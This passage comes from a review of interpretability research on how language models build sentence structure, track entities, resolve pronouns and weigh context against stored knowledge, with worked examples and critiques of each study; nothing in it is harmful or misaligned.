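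The same *B* has to work for every word of every sentence. The researchers chose it using a treebank, so that the estimates came as close as possible to the depths that linguists had marked. For sentences of *n* words each, they minimised

Σ over sentences (1/*n*) Σ over words | true depth − |*B* *h*ᵢ|² |

With another matrix, *B*, the squared length of *B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ) estimates how many links separate two words in the tree. Joining the words by the shortest estimated distances recovers the shape of the tree, and the estimated depths show which word in each linked pair depends on the other.

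Hewitt and Manning found such matrices for BERT and for ELMo, an older model that is not a transformer, but not for baselines such as word representations that ignore context, so the linear map can't recover the tree from the words alone. Hewitt adds in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, his explanation of the method, that a probe shows only whether a model encodes a property in a form that the probe can extract. The recovered trees contain mistakes that no ordinary parsing program would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb.

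### Two readings of "The dog found"

Lyu, Marslen-Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Finding structure during incremental speech comprehension*, applied the depth probe to sentences whose structure stays ambiguous for several words. They wrote 60 sets of sentences, each containing a pair that differs only in the first verb, such as "The dog found in the park was covered in mud" and "The dog walked in the park was covered in mud".

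Each verb allows an active reading, in which the dog does the finding or walking, and a passive reading, in which somebody finds the dog or takes it for a walk. The word "was" shows that the passive reading is correct in both sentences, but the earlier words suggest the passive reading with "found" and the active reading with "walked". "Found" usually takes a direct object, and "in the park" appears where the object should be. "Walked" doesn't need an object, so "The dog walked in the park" sounds complete. In a database of verb uses, the verbs like "found" took a direct object 71% of the time on average, and the verbs like "walked" 44%.

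The researchers used a version of BERT with 24 layers and trained a separate probe for each layer. The probe for layer 14 was best at identifying the main verb of complete sentences. They then gave BERT "The dog found", "The dog found in", "The dog found in the" and so on, and recorded the estimated depths after every word.

To interpret these depths, they compared the depths of the first three words with two landmarks. If the dog found something, "found" is the main verb and has depth 0, "dog" attaches to it at depth 1, and "the" attaches to "dog" at depth 2, so the active landmark is (2, 1, 0). If somebody found the dog, the main verb comes later. "Dog" will attach to that verb at depth 1, and both "the" and "found" attach to "dog" at depth 2, so the passive landmark is (2, 1, 2).

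The distance from each landmark is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Suppose the probe estimates the depths as (2, 1, 0.5) after "The dog found". The dot product with the passive landmark is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the vectors have lengths √5.25 ≈ 2.29 and 3, so the similarity is 6 / (2.29 × 3) ≈ 0.873 and the distance is 0.127. The same calculation gives 0.024 for the active landmark, so the estimate is much closer to the active reading. The table adds two more invented vectors.

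| Estimated depths of "the", "dog" and "found" | Distance from passive (2, 1, 2) | Distance from active (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0.5) | 0.127 | 0.024 |
| (2, 1, 1.5) | 0.010 | 0.170 |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.111 | 0.106 |

Raising the depth of "found" from 0.5 to 1.5 moves the fragment to the passive side. The last row differs from the first only in the depth of "the", yet the preference for the active reading almost disappears, which is a weakness of the measure.

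A parse tree puts "the" at depth 2 in both readings, but a reviewer noticed that the probe's estimated depth for "the" differed between sentences with verbs like "found" and those with verbs like "walked". In their published reply, Lyu and colleagues confirmed the difference and suggested that information about the context had leaked into the probe during training. They also reported that "the" contributed little to the depth vectors compared with nouns and verbs, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

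### Which cues moved BERT's reading

Sentences with verbs like "found" moved steadily towards the passive landmark after the verb and reached it most clearly at "was". Sentences with verbs like "walked" first moved towards the active landmark, then turned back towards the passive one at "was". These are typical paths, and the paths of individual sentences overlapped a great deal.

People showed a similar pattern. Thirty people heard each sentence up to the first verb and made up an ending, and another 18 did so after hearing it through "in the park". Listeners who took "The dog found in the park" as passive still had to supply a main verb, so the share of endings with a main verb shows how many preferred that reading. The share was lower after verbs like "walked", and the results for the two kinds of sentence again overlapped.

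Lyu and colleagues then tested what explained the differences between individual sentences. They used a collection of 3.4 billion tokens to calculate how often each verb took a direct object and how often each subject noun appeared as an agent or a patient. A king, for example, is a more likely agent than a dog. From "in" up to the main verb, sentences whose verbs more often took an object tended to be closer to the passive landmark. BERT's measures also correlated with the share of people who had supplied a main verb.

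To combine the noun and the verb, the researchers calculated two indices:

passive index = (patient uses / agent uses of the noun) × (uses of the verb with an object / uses without)

active index = (agent uses / patient uses of the noun) × (uses of the verb without an object / uses with)

Sentences closer to the passive landmark had a higher passive index and a lower active index. These findings are a single result, because each index is 1 divided by the other. For example, if a noun is an agent 300 times and a patient 100 times, and a verb takes an object in 70% of its uses, the passive index is 1/3 × 7/3, or about 0.78, and the active index is 3 × 3/7, or about 1.29. The study's correlations use only ranks, and ranking the sentences by one index reverses their ranking by the other.

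An index that multiplies two cues can correlate with BERT's reading even if only one of them affects it. The evidence that the verb affects the reading is stronger, because "found" and "walked" appear in otherwise identical sentences. The noun changes only between sets of sentences, along with the verbs and the rest of the sentence. Replacing only "dog" with "king" would have tested the noun in the same way.

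The change over time is better evidence that BERT itself does some of the combining. The probe estimates the depth of "found" only from that word's state, so it can't have brought in the new words when the estimate changes after "in the park". BERT's attention heads must have changed the state. The probe may still have added up separate pieces of evidence within that state, since it first computes a weighted sum.

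### Matching the measures to brain activity

Sixteen people listened to the sentences while the researchers recorded the electrical and magnetic activity of their brains. The analysis covered the 120 sentences with verbs like "found" and "walked" and, for each, three 600-millisecond periods starting at the first verb, the preposition ("in") and the main verb.

Parse depths and brain signals have no common unit, so the researchers compared patterns of similarity:

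1. They calculated how much each pair of sentences differed in BERT's depths. With 120 sentences, there are 7,140 pairs.
2. They calculated how much the same pairs differed in brain activity within a sphere of 10 millimetres radius and a window of 60 milliseconds.
3. They computed the rank correlation between the two sets of differences.
4. They repeated this across the surface of the brain and over time, and corrected for the number of tests.

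A positive correlation means that sentences with similar depths in BERT also produced similar activity in that part of the brain at that time.

BERT's depths matched brain activity in all three periods, in frontal and temporal regions on both sides of the brain at the first verb and mainly on the left later. As expected, only the distance from the active landmark matched brain activity at the first verb, and only the distance from the passive landmark did so from the preposition onwards. This is consistent with listeners first taking the dog as the finder and then changing their minds.

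The result for the passive landmark at the main verb was marginal, with a *p* value of 0.06 where the study required less than 0.05. The account predicts the clearest effect at this point, when it has become clear that every sentence is passive. Other measures did match brain activity at the main verb, including how much the depth of the first verb had changed since the listener first heard it. That match began in the left posterior temporal and inferior parietal regions, at about the point when the sounds had ruled out every other word, then spread towards the front of the brain.

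Some of the matches can't reflect sentence structure, because at the first verb they began as soon as the verb did, before listeners could have recognised it. The researchers attribute these early matches to the subject nouns, which differed between sets and affect both the depths and brain activity. The nouns could also explain part of the later matches, because the depth vectors always include the noun.

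After a reviewer asked whether BERT adds anything to simpler measures, Lyu and colleagues tested those measures on the same recordings. How often the verb takes an object did not match brain activity at the first verb, whether calculated from the text collection or from people's endings. The shares of endings with a prepositional phrase or a main verb did not match brain activity in the later periods either, and removing their influence left most of BERT's matches unchanged. BERT therefore has an advantage over the simpler measures, but the comparison favours it. Its vector of several depths can distinguish sentences in more ways than a single probability, and it includes the newest word, while people's endings reflect what they expected before hearing that word. The reviewers disagreed about the value of the approach, and one still doubted after the revision that the language model added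 much. In its final assessment, the journal judged *Finding structure during incremental speech comprehension* valuable and its evidence convincing.

All of these results are correlations. The researchers did not change anything in BERT or in the listeners' brains, so a property that affects both, such as how common a noun is, could produce a match even if the two do not work out the structure in the same way. In a further analysis, matches with the passive index on the right side of the brain predicted later matches with BERT's depths on the left, but this does not prove that one influenced the other.

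BERT also reads differently from people. It processes "The dog found in" from the beginning and reuses nothing it computed for "The dog found". Its attention works in both directions, so each new word can change the states of all the earlier ones. This makes it easy to see how a new word changes the reading of an old one, but it makes BERT a poor model of a listener, who hears each word once and has to build on the interpretation so far. A next-word model never revises the state of "found", so any change of reading has to appear in the states of later words. This fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that the states of many words in GPT-OSS carry information about sentence structure.

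### Features behind a wrong first reading

A garden-path sentence invites a wrong first reading. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied how two next-word models process three types of garden-path sentence, using 24 sentences of each type. The models were Pythia with 70 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion.

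| Type | Ambiguous fragment | Verb that forces the tempting reading | Verb that forces the other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | "After the politician signed the bill" | rejected | arrived |
| Guitarist | "The guitarist knew the song" | wrote | said |
| Woman | "The woman brought the mail" | moved | shown |

The next word a model predicts shows which reading it gives more weight to. In a sentence that begins "After the politician signed the bill", a comma means that the politician signed the bill, while "was" makes the bill the subject of a new clause. For the other two sentence types, the researchers compared a full stop with "was".

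Both models' preferences shifted in the right direction when the verb changed. On the ambiguous fragments, they preferred the comma for the politician type and "was" for the guitarist type, and people also find the guitarist type easier to read that way. Changing "signed" to "arrived" only brought Pythia's preference for the comma close to zero. But a writer would normally put a comma after "arrived", and the models chose the right reading when it was there.

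Sentences of the "woman" type have the same construction as "The dog found in the park". After fragments such as "The woman shown the mail", Pythia gave low probabilities to both the full stop and "was", and predicted "to", which fits either reading. Hanna and Mueller left this type out of their main analysis of the model's internal states, so their results concern different ambiguities from the ones Lyu and colleagues studied.

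A single unit of a model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Hanna and Mueller instead used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a part of the model's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. An autoencoder turns the state *x* into a list of values *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the state:

*f* = max(0, *W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

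*x* ≈ *W*ₔ *f* + *b*

*W*ₑ and *W*ₔ are learned matrices, and *b* and *c* are learned lists of constants. Each number in *f* is the value of one feature. The autoencoders for Pythia had 32,768 features each, and those for Gemma had 16,384.

The researchers wanted to know which features made a model favour one reading. Testing this directly means setting each feature to zero and measuring the change in the preference between the two continuations, which takes too long for so many features. They estimated the change by

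effect ≈ value of the feature × average slope of the preference

and averaged the slope over ten steps between zero and the feature's actual value. For example, a feature with a value of 0.4 and an average slope of 0.5 has an estimated effect of 0.2. For Pythia, they kept features whose effect was larger than 0.1 in either direction. This gave 65 features for the politician type and 155 for the guitarist type, and they labelled each by looking at the texts in which it was most active.

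Most of these features, particularly in the early layers, respond to a single word. One responds to "the" and affected the model's preference, even though that word should favour neither reading. Features in later layers respond to grammatical roles across many sentences. Some are active on the subjects of clauses such as "the song was too long" in "The guitarist knew the song was too long", some on object nouns, and some wherever a subordinate clause could end.

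The selected features don't add up to a full explanation. Hanna and Mueller measured how far they alone could reproduce the model's preference:

(preference with only these features − preference with none) / (preference of the whole model − preference with none)

A complete explanation would score 1. Pythia's features scored 0.20 on the guitarist-type sentences and 3.48 on the politician-type sentences. The second score means the features pushed the preference more than three times as far as the whole model did, so the list must be missing features that push the other way. Gemma's features scored 0.07 and 0.23. Getting close to 1 takes many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

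### Changing the features

The researchers could still test whether the features they had labelled affect the model's output. In "After the politician signed the bill", they set Pythia's subject features to a high value at "bill" and its object features to zero. They also switched the end-of-clause features on at "signed" and off at "bill". Pythia then preferred "was" to the comma. Doing the reverse to the guitarist sentences made the model favour the full stop over "was". Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect. The results also held on a larger collection with almost 8,000 sentences of each type, so the features are unlikely to suit only the sentences used to find them.

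This is stronger evidence than a match between depths and brain activity, because changing the internal states changed the prediction in the intended direction. The effect on the reading as a whole is less certain, since the test compares only two possible next tokens. In Gemma, editing the internal states for the guitarist sentences raised the probability of the full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered that of "was" to one in a billion. This made the full stop more likely than "was", but some other token was much more likely than either. The edit clearly removed one reading, but the evidence that it produced the other is weaker.

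### Does the model keep both readings?

A model processing "After the politician signed the bill" could settle on one reading or keep both available. Hanna and Mueller counted a reading as present if its features were active. In Pythia's later layers, on average more than half of the features for each reading were active in both types of sentence.

The average shares for the two readings are both above 50%, so at least some sentences must have activated features of both. If each sentence had activated the features of only one reading, even if that reading varied between sentences, the two averages could add up to at most 100%.

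The researchers also trained a probe related to the structural probe of Hewitt and Manning. It takes the states of two words and gives probabilities for the possible links between them. For the politician type, the probe gave more probability to the reading in which "bill" is the object of "signed", and for the guitarist type it gave more to a new clause. However, it gave moderate probability to both readings at every layer except the last, where the probe worked poorly. This is only limited evidence that the model represents both readings, because a probe that outputs probabilities never gives exactly zero, and this one also gave some probability to the excluded reading when the verb allowed only one.

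A next-word model should keep both readings, since either a comma or "was" may follow and training rewards it for giving probability to both. Hanna and Mueller distinguish this from recognising an ambiguity, which would require some part of the model to register that the two readings exclude each other. Their experiments don't show whether such a part exists. In the brain recordings, Lyu and colleagues found a match with only one landmark in each period, but a missing match is weak evidence that listeners had dropped the other reading, and the researchers say their method doesn't test this directly.

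### Answering questions afterwards

People who have read "The boy fed the chicken smiled" often say that the boy fed the chicken, even though "smiled" rules out that reading and the sentence means that someone fed the chicken to the boy. Hanna and Mueller asked the models pairs of questions such as "Did the boy smile?" and "Did the boy feed the chicken?", whose correct answers are yes and no. Pythia gave the same answer every time, so it scored 50%. Gemma scored 83.3% on the guitarist type and 70.9% on the politician type.

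If Gemma had answered from the structure it built while reading, the features that determined its choice between the two readings should also have influenced its answers. The researchers identified the features that affected the choice between yes and no, and compared the two sets. The sets had no features in common for the guitarist type and shared 0.2% for the politician type. Most of the important features for the questions were unrelated to grammar. Some were active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course", and pushed the answer towards yes.

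Two lists of features could miss a shared one because each covers only a small part of the model's behaviour, so the researchers also changed the earlier features directly. Turning subject features up and object features down to zero, or the reverse, hardly affected Gemma's answers. Removing the ten strongest features for either reading usually changed the score by no more than a few points. The largest changes were on the politician questions, where removing features found with the woman type raised the score to 79.2% or lowered it to 60.4%. These are changes of four and five answers out of 48, as there were two questions for each of 24 sentences.

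In Gemma, the features that predict how a garden-path sentence will continue have little influence on the model's later answers about it. The model doesn't seem to repair its first reading, and the researchers found no sign that it builds a new grammatical analysis when it reaches the question. Both conclusions depend on the features that the autoencoders happened to separate and on a 2-billion-parameter model from 2024. A model could also answer many of these questions correctly from the words alone, without working out the structure, because "smiled" is in the sentence and only the boy is likely to smile.

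## How is earlier text combined with what the model already knows?

Answering from single words, as Gemma may have done with its yes–no questions, is less reliable in a longer passage, because a later sentence can change the situation that an earlier one described. For example, one sentence might describe a chest that contains only a key, and the next might describe you picking up the key. To infer that the chest is now empty, a reader has to combine both sentences with the general knowledge that an object taken out of a container is no longer inside.

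### Reading the contents of a beaker

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such unstated consequences in the hidden states of BART and T5. In both models, an encoder processes the whole input in both directions, as BERT does, and a decoder then generates a continuation one token at a time.

In the first test, Alchemy, each text lists the contents of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The researchers trained the models to predict the next instruction in these texts, then froze the models. They trained a linear probe to recover each beaker's current contents from the model's states at the words that gave its initial contents. The encoder works in both directions, so those states can reflect later instructions. The second test used TextWorld, software that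 generates text adventure games. There they trained the probe to recover facts such as whether a door was locked, with "unknown" as a possible answer.

The table shows the percentage of beakers or objects for which every recovered fact was correct.

| Method | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5, trained further on the task | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on T5, without that further training | 74.1 | 94.3 |
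| Probe on a model that had only the further training | 62.8 | 81.2 |
| Always answer with the initial state | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Always answer with the most common state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

Pre-training on ordinary text contributed much more than training on the task. Scores for complete situations were far lower, with the probe getting all seven beakers right in only 14.3% of the Alchemy texts. In Alchemy, the information about a beaker was mostly in the model's representations of the words describing it, but in TextWorld, probing the words for a different object lowered the score by only 1 to 3 points.

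To test whether the decoder uses these states, Li and colleagues wrote two texts about the same beakers, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other the second. They took the encoder's states for the first text and replaced those that described the second beaker with the states from the other text. The mixed states should then represent both beakers as empty. When T5 generated the next instruction from the mixed states, it was compatible with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original sets of states. For BART the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%.

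### Cases that need no tracking

In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) reanalysed the Alchemy results and found that most cases required no tracking. In 62.7% of them, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, the beaker had been emptied, often by an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker", which gives the answer whatever the beaker held before. The probe was right on 86.8% of these cases but on only 3.1% of the remaining 12.4%. It was about 13 points more accurate than always guessing that the contents hadn't changed, and almost all of that gain must therefore come from emptied beakers.

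The objection also applies to the editing experiment, in which a single instruction emptied each beaker. The edit shows that the encoder's states affect what the decoder writes, but not that those states combine several changes in the right order.

Kim and Schuster then designed a task without these shortcuts. A text describes the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model must complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains the". An answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. The objects are ordinary items that could be in any box, so knowing where things usually are doesn't help. No operation empties a box without naming what was in it.

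The models had to name what a box contained, and their answers were compared with a baseline that chose up to three objects at random from the clauses mentioning that box. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and Flan-T5, a T5 model with further training on instructions, mostly repeated the initial contents. Only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. After seven operations on a box, it still named the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. It did worse when an operation was "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which requires working out from the earlier text which objects move.

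All the GPT-3.5 models, including one that had no training on human feedback, did better than the GPT-3 models, and all of them had trained on large amounts of computer code. Programs constantly change the values of variables, so learning to predict code may teach a model to follow such changes. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) found the same advantage in open models. A model trained mainly on text can still learn the task from examples. T5 became nearly perfect after fine-tuning, while the same network starting from random weights mostly answered that the box was empty.

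### Stories instead of boxes

Few readers could keep track of seven boxes without looking back at the text. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, replaced the boxes with short stories in which a character tidies her room and moves up to four objects between containers. They gave 48 people 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. They tested models by comparing the probabilities of two continuations, only one of which was consistent with the object's last location.

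People chose the right continuation 79.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 89.0% on stories with one object and one container to 76.0% on stories with three objects and three containers. It did not reliably depend on how recently the story had mentioned the object. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to the human level at 410 million and 89.6% at 12 billion. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were close to perfect.

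The researchers repeated the test with invented words such as "pothlard" for the objects, and with improbable objects such as volcanoes. Accuracy changed by no more than 3 percentage points, so the models weren't guessing from where keys or letters usually are. They still treated the invented words as unusual, assigning stories that contained them probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower.

These stories require less tracking than the boxes do. In the published examples, no object moves more than once after the character first puts it down or notices it, so the answer is always the container in the last phrase that moves the object. The two continuations also differ in where the object goes next, which affects their probabilities for reasons unrelated to its current location. The 410-million figure is good evidence that small models can find an object's latest location in a story, but weaker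 evidence that they represent the whole room.

### Gathering the answer at the question

A model could solve the boxes task by updating a record of all seven boxes after each sentence, or by collecting the information about one box only after reading the question. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested both possibilities, mainly in the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama. They trained probes on the model's internal state at "the" in "Box 1 contains the", the last word before the answer.

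Probes trained to predict which box held each object were less than 30% accurate on the objects in the text, where guessing would give about 12%. Probes trained to predict only whether each object was in the box in question were almost 90% accurate, where chance was 50%. The state at the end therefore contained the contents of the requested box but no usable record of the others. The researchers also looked for the box's earlier contents in earlier layers, which would suggest that the model applied the operations one after another, but they found no such order. The model seems to combine all the relevant sentences at roughly the same depth.

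When an object is added to a box, the model does much of this by matching positions. Some attention heads find the earlier mention of the box, others pass on the matching object's place in the list, and heads in later layers copy the object itself. When an object is removed, the state of its name carries a signal, which the researchers call a "remove tag", that makes the model less likely to name the object later. Erasing the signal at the object's name made the model name the object again. The state of the box number contained similar information tied to the particular box, but erasing it there had no effect.

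The tag therefore removes an object from every box. The standard task can't show this, because each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text in which this removal should cause errors, 300 of each, and measured how often the model wrongly left out the object. They then erased the tag in the texts where the model had done so.

| Text | Object left out, Code Llama (13 billion) | Object left out, Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | Errors corrected, Code Llama | Errors corrected, Llama 3.1 |
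|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; an instruction removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill; an instruction removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| An instruction removes the peach and another puts it back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The first row is the least clear. Removing a hat from a box that never contained it makes little sense, so a reader might conclude that the writer meant Box 3. The second row doesn't have this ambiguity. The larger model hardly ever failed on the third kind of text, so its 50% there is based on only a few errors.

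These results differ from those of Li and colleagues partly because the models differ. An encoder can carry information from a later instruction back to the words describing a beaker, which a next-word model can't do. A next-word model also processes the box descriptions before the question identifies a box, so collecting the information at the end is efficient. Code Llama's weakness is that its removal signal depends only on the object, not on the object and the box together.

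### A pronoun that depends on one word

In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul. Changing the last word to "available" makes "he" refer to George. To work this out, a reader needs the word order, which shows who was calling, and the general knowledge that a caller can succeed or fail and that the person called can be busy. The pair is a Winograd schema, like the sentence about Sid and Mark in the tests on scrambled text.

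Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, tested masked models on 200 such pairs. They hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two names in its place. Under the strict score, a model passes a pair only if it gives the right name the higher probability in both sentences, so a model that ignores the last word gets 0%. Under the weak score, the last word only has to shift the model's preference in the right direction, and chance is 50%.

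| Model | Strict score | Weak score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, small version | 11.0 | 59.5 |
| RoBERTa, large version | 12.5 | 70.0 |
| ALBERT, largest version | 31.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4 | 51.0 | not measured |
| GPT-4, reasoning in writing first | 67.3 | not measured |
| People | 94.1 | not measured |

GPT-4 with written reasoning was right on 82% of single sentences, and people were right on 87%. Much of the gap in the table therefore comes from requiring both answers in a pair to be right. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

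The researchers chose the largest ALBERT for a closer look, because it had the most correct pairs to study. It has 12 layers with 64 attention heads each, and every layer uses the same weights, so head 8 is the same component throughout. Using activation patching, they swapped in one state at a time from the other sentence of the pair and calculated

effect = [P(right name) / P(wrong name)] before the swap ÷ [P(right name) / P(wrong name)] after it

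For example, if the swap changes the probability of "Paul" from 0.6 to 0.2 and that of "George" from 0.2 to 0.5, the ratio between them falls from 3 to 0.4, and the effect is 3 ÷ 0.4, or 7.5. An effect of 1 would mean that the swap did not change the ratio.

Information from "successful" reached the pronoun roughly as follows:

1. In the early layers, only swapping the state of "successful" itself had a large effect.
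2. In the middle layers, heads 8 and 11 moved information from "successful" to other parts of the sentence. In this example it reached the words "tried to call" and a comma.
3. From about layer 8, heads 45 and 53 brought the information to the two names.
4. In the last layer, head 60 gave more weight to one of the names when processing the hidden pronoun, which decided the answer.

In one control, swapping states between "wasn't accessible" and "wasn't available", which mean nearly the same, had no significant effect, so the path carries more than the identity of the word. The other control used "They tried to call George but ___ weren't" or "wasn't", where the singular or plural verb identifies the right name without general knowledge. In this case, the information went mostly straight from the verb to the hidden pronoun. The longer route through the rest of the sentence was therefore specific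 to cases that depend on meaning, although some heads took part in both.

A model might get some of these pairs right from associations between single words. For example, "tasty" suggests a pie rather than a boat. Yamakoshi and colleagues checked whether the embedding of the last word was more similar to that of the right name or noun than to that of the wrong one. This rule solved only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT got right, depending on the measure of similarity.

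The paper describes its evidence for a model of the situation as preliminary, and its design does not test word order, because the two nouns keep their order within every pair. Swapping the names to give "George tried to call Paul" would reverse the right answers and test whether the path depends on who called whom or only on a link between "successful" and the first person mentioned. Swapping one head at a time also misses heads that can each do the job alone, because when one is swapped, another takes over.

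### When a passage contradicts stored knowledge

In the story of Paul and George, general knowledge helps to interpret the text. The two can also conflict, as when a passage gives the capital of Slovenia as Oz. Earlier studies counted how often a model kept its original answer in such cases. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, instead measured how far a passage *c* changes the probabilities of all the answers *a* to a question *q*. They call this the persuasion score:

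persuasion(*c*, *q*) = Σ P(*a* | *c*, *q*) × log [ P(*a* | *c*, *q*) / P(*a* | *q*) ]

Lasri and colleagues used the same calculation to compare predictions with and without word order. The score is zero if the passage changes nothing. Averaging it over many passages gives the question's susceptibility:

susceptibility(*q*) = Σ P(*c*) × persuasion(*c*, *q*)

As an invented example, suppose a passage makes the odds of "Oz" 50 times higher. If the model gave "Oz" a probability of 0.1 and the real capital 0.9 before the passage, the probability of "Oz" rises to about 0.85 and the score is 1.54. If it gave "Oz" only 0.001, the probability rises to about 0.05 and the score is 0.14. The evidence is the same in both cases, but it has much less effect when the model's stored knowledge is strong.

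Du and colleagues tested Pythia models of six sizes on 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals. For each kind, they used 50 real names, 50 invented names and 600 short passages. Some passages stated an answer, others added "Definitely", and others denied it. Passages that mentioned the person or place in the question had significantly higher persuasion scores than other passages for 95–100% of the open questions and 83–100% of the yes–no questions, depending on the model. Passages with "Definitely" were more persuasive for yes–no questions. In one model they studied more closely, names that were more common in the training text had lower susceptibility, meaning that the passages changed the model's answers about them less.

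We would expect the last finding from a model that weighs both sources, as in the invented example. The model could trust passages about familiar and unfamiliar names equally and still show this result, because the same evidence changes a confident prediction less. Susceptibility is also an average over passages, and only 6 in 600 of them mention the name in question, so it partly measures how easily unrelated text changes an answer.

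The persuasion score measures the size of a change in the model's answers but not its direction. A passage that gives the right capital and raises its probability from 0.9 to 0.99 scores 0.07, although it agrees with what the model has stored. On the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, passages that got the model to give their answer scored significantly higher than the others for only 59% of the kinds of fact with open questions, and 34% with yes–no questions. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced another score, which measures how far a passage moves the answers towards a chosen target.

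### Familiar words on an arbitrary grid

A passage can also give words a new relation unconnected to their usual meanings. Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed unrelated words on a square grid and took random walks across it, moving to a neighbouring word at each step. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only the resulting list of words. As the list grew, the model quite suddenly became much better at predicting a word that could come next. The layout of the words along the main directions of variation in the model's internal states also increasingly resembled the grid.

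The meaning "apple" has from training doesn't include being next to "bird" on a grid, so the list must have changed the states. The researchers note that similar experiments with images have produced very similar results in people. They interpreted the result as learning a map of the grid.

Copying, a much simpler mechanism, could explain the predictions. An induction head is an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed them. In a random walk, every word that follows "apple" is one of its neighbours, so once "apple" has appeared earlier in the text, a model that only copies will always predict a permitted word. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) summarises two blog posts from that year that make this argument. Arditi identified induction heads in the same Llama model and argued that they fully explain the sudden improvement,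 and Ransome reproduced the findings on other arrangements.

A better test would use steps that the walk has never taken. If the list has gone from "bird" to "apple" but never back, copying gives no reason to predict "bird" after "apple", while a map of the grid does. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the task with models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters and marks the point at which copying becomes possible. Its score is the total probability that the model gives to the current word's neighbours. A model that spread its probability evenly over a four-by-four grid would score about 20%.

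Copying might also produce some of the grid layout in the hidden states. When attention heads add information from nearby words to a word's state, words that often appear together end up with more similar states. In a random walk, these words are neighbours on the grid. The layout could then be a by-product of this mixing that the model doesn't use.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) examined this question in Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. It uses two measures of the layout. Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between the states of neighbouring words, so it falls as neighbours become more alike:

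energy = Σ over neighbouring pairs | *h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ |²

The energy would also fall to zero if all the states became identical, which would destroy the grid. The second measure, distance correlation, is higher when words further apart on the grid also have states further apart. Longer lists generally improved both measures, which confirms the original finding, but sometimes the layout formed early and then deteriorated. The models also had difficulty using the layouts they had formed. A clear layout in the hidden states is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the relation in a form it can apply.

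### A shared internal format

If a model combines stored knowledge with a passage, later components need the result in a form they can use for different purposes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that models have representations of roughly this kind. The idea comes from a theory of the human brain in which most processing is automatic, but a small part enters a "global workspace" and becomes available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other uses.

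The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in an internal state would change the words the model eventually writes. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of input and output numbers. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers averaged these effects over many contexts to find the concepts a state is "poised to verbalize". They call the resulting set of representations the J-space, which occupies a band of intermediate layers, and argue that it has the properties of a workspace.

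Anthropic, which carried out the research, also invited outside commentary. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory that inspired the work, contributed *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, and the paper was revised partly in response. Their commentary is therefore closer to an expert review than to an independent test. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

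The lens averages over many contexts, which favours representations that push the model towards the same words wherever they occur. Information that the onion did the chopping has different effects depending on what comes next. It should favour "onion" after "The one holding the knife was the" and "chef" after "The one in danger was the". Averaging could largely cancel such effects, so a role could be missing from the J-space and still influence the model's answers.

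Finding a concept in a workspace would also not show how the model arrived at it. The concept "onion" could be available for speech or reasoning whether the model had identified the onion as the agent from word order, stored knowledge or a story about a cartoon kitchen. To test for integration, an experimenter would have to change each source separately and check whether the same part of the J-space responds to all of them.

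## Does the model use the information found inside it?

A hidden state can contain information that the model never uses. Wei and colleagues found that BERT sometimes chose the more common form of a verb even though its hidden states contained the information needed to choose the right one. Even when a probe is accurate, it may have learned the task by itself, which researchers can check by giving it a meaningless task. The model's later layers may also not use the information, which researchers can check only with an intervention.

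### Giving the probe a meaningless task

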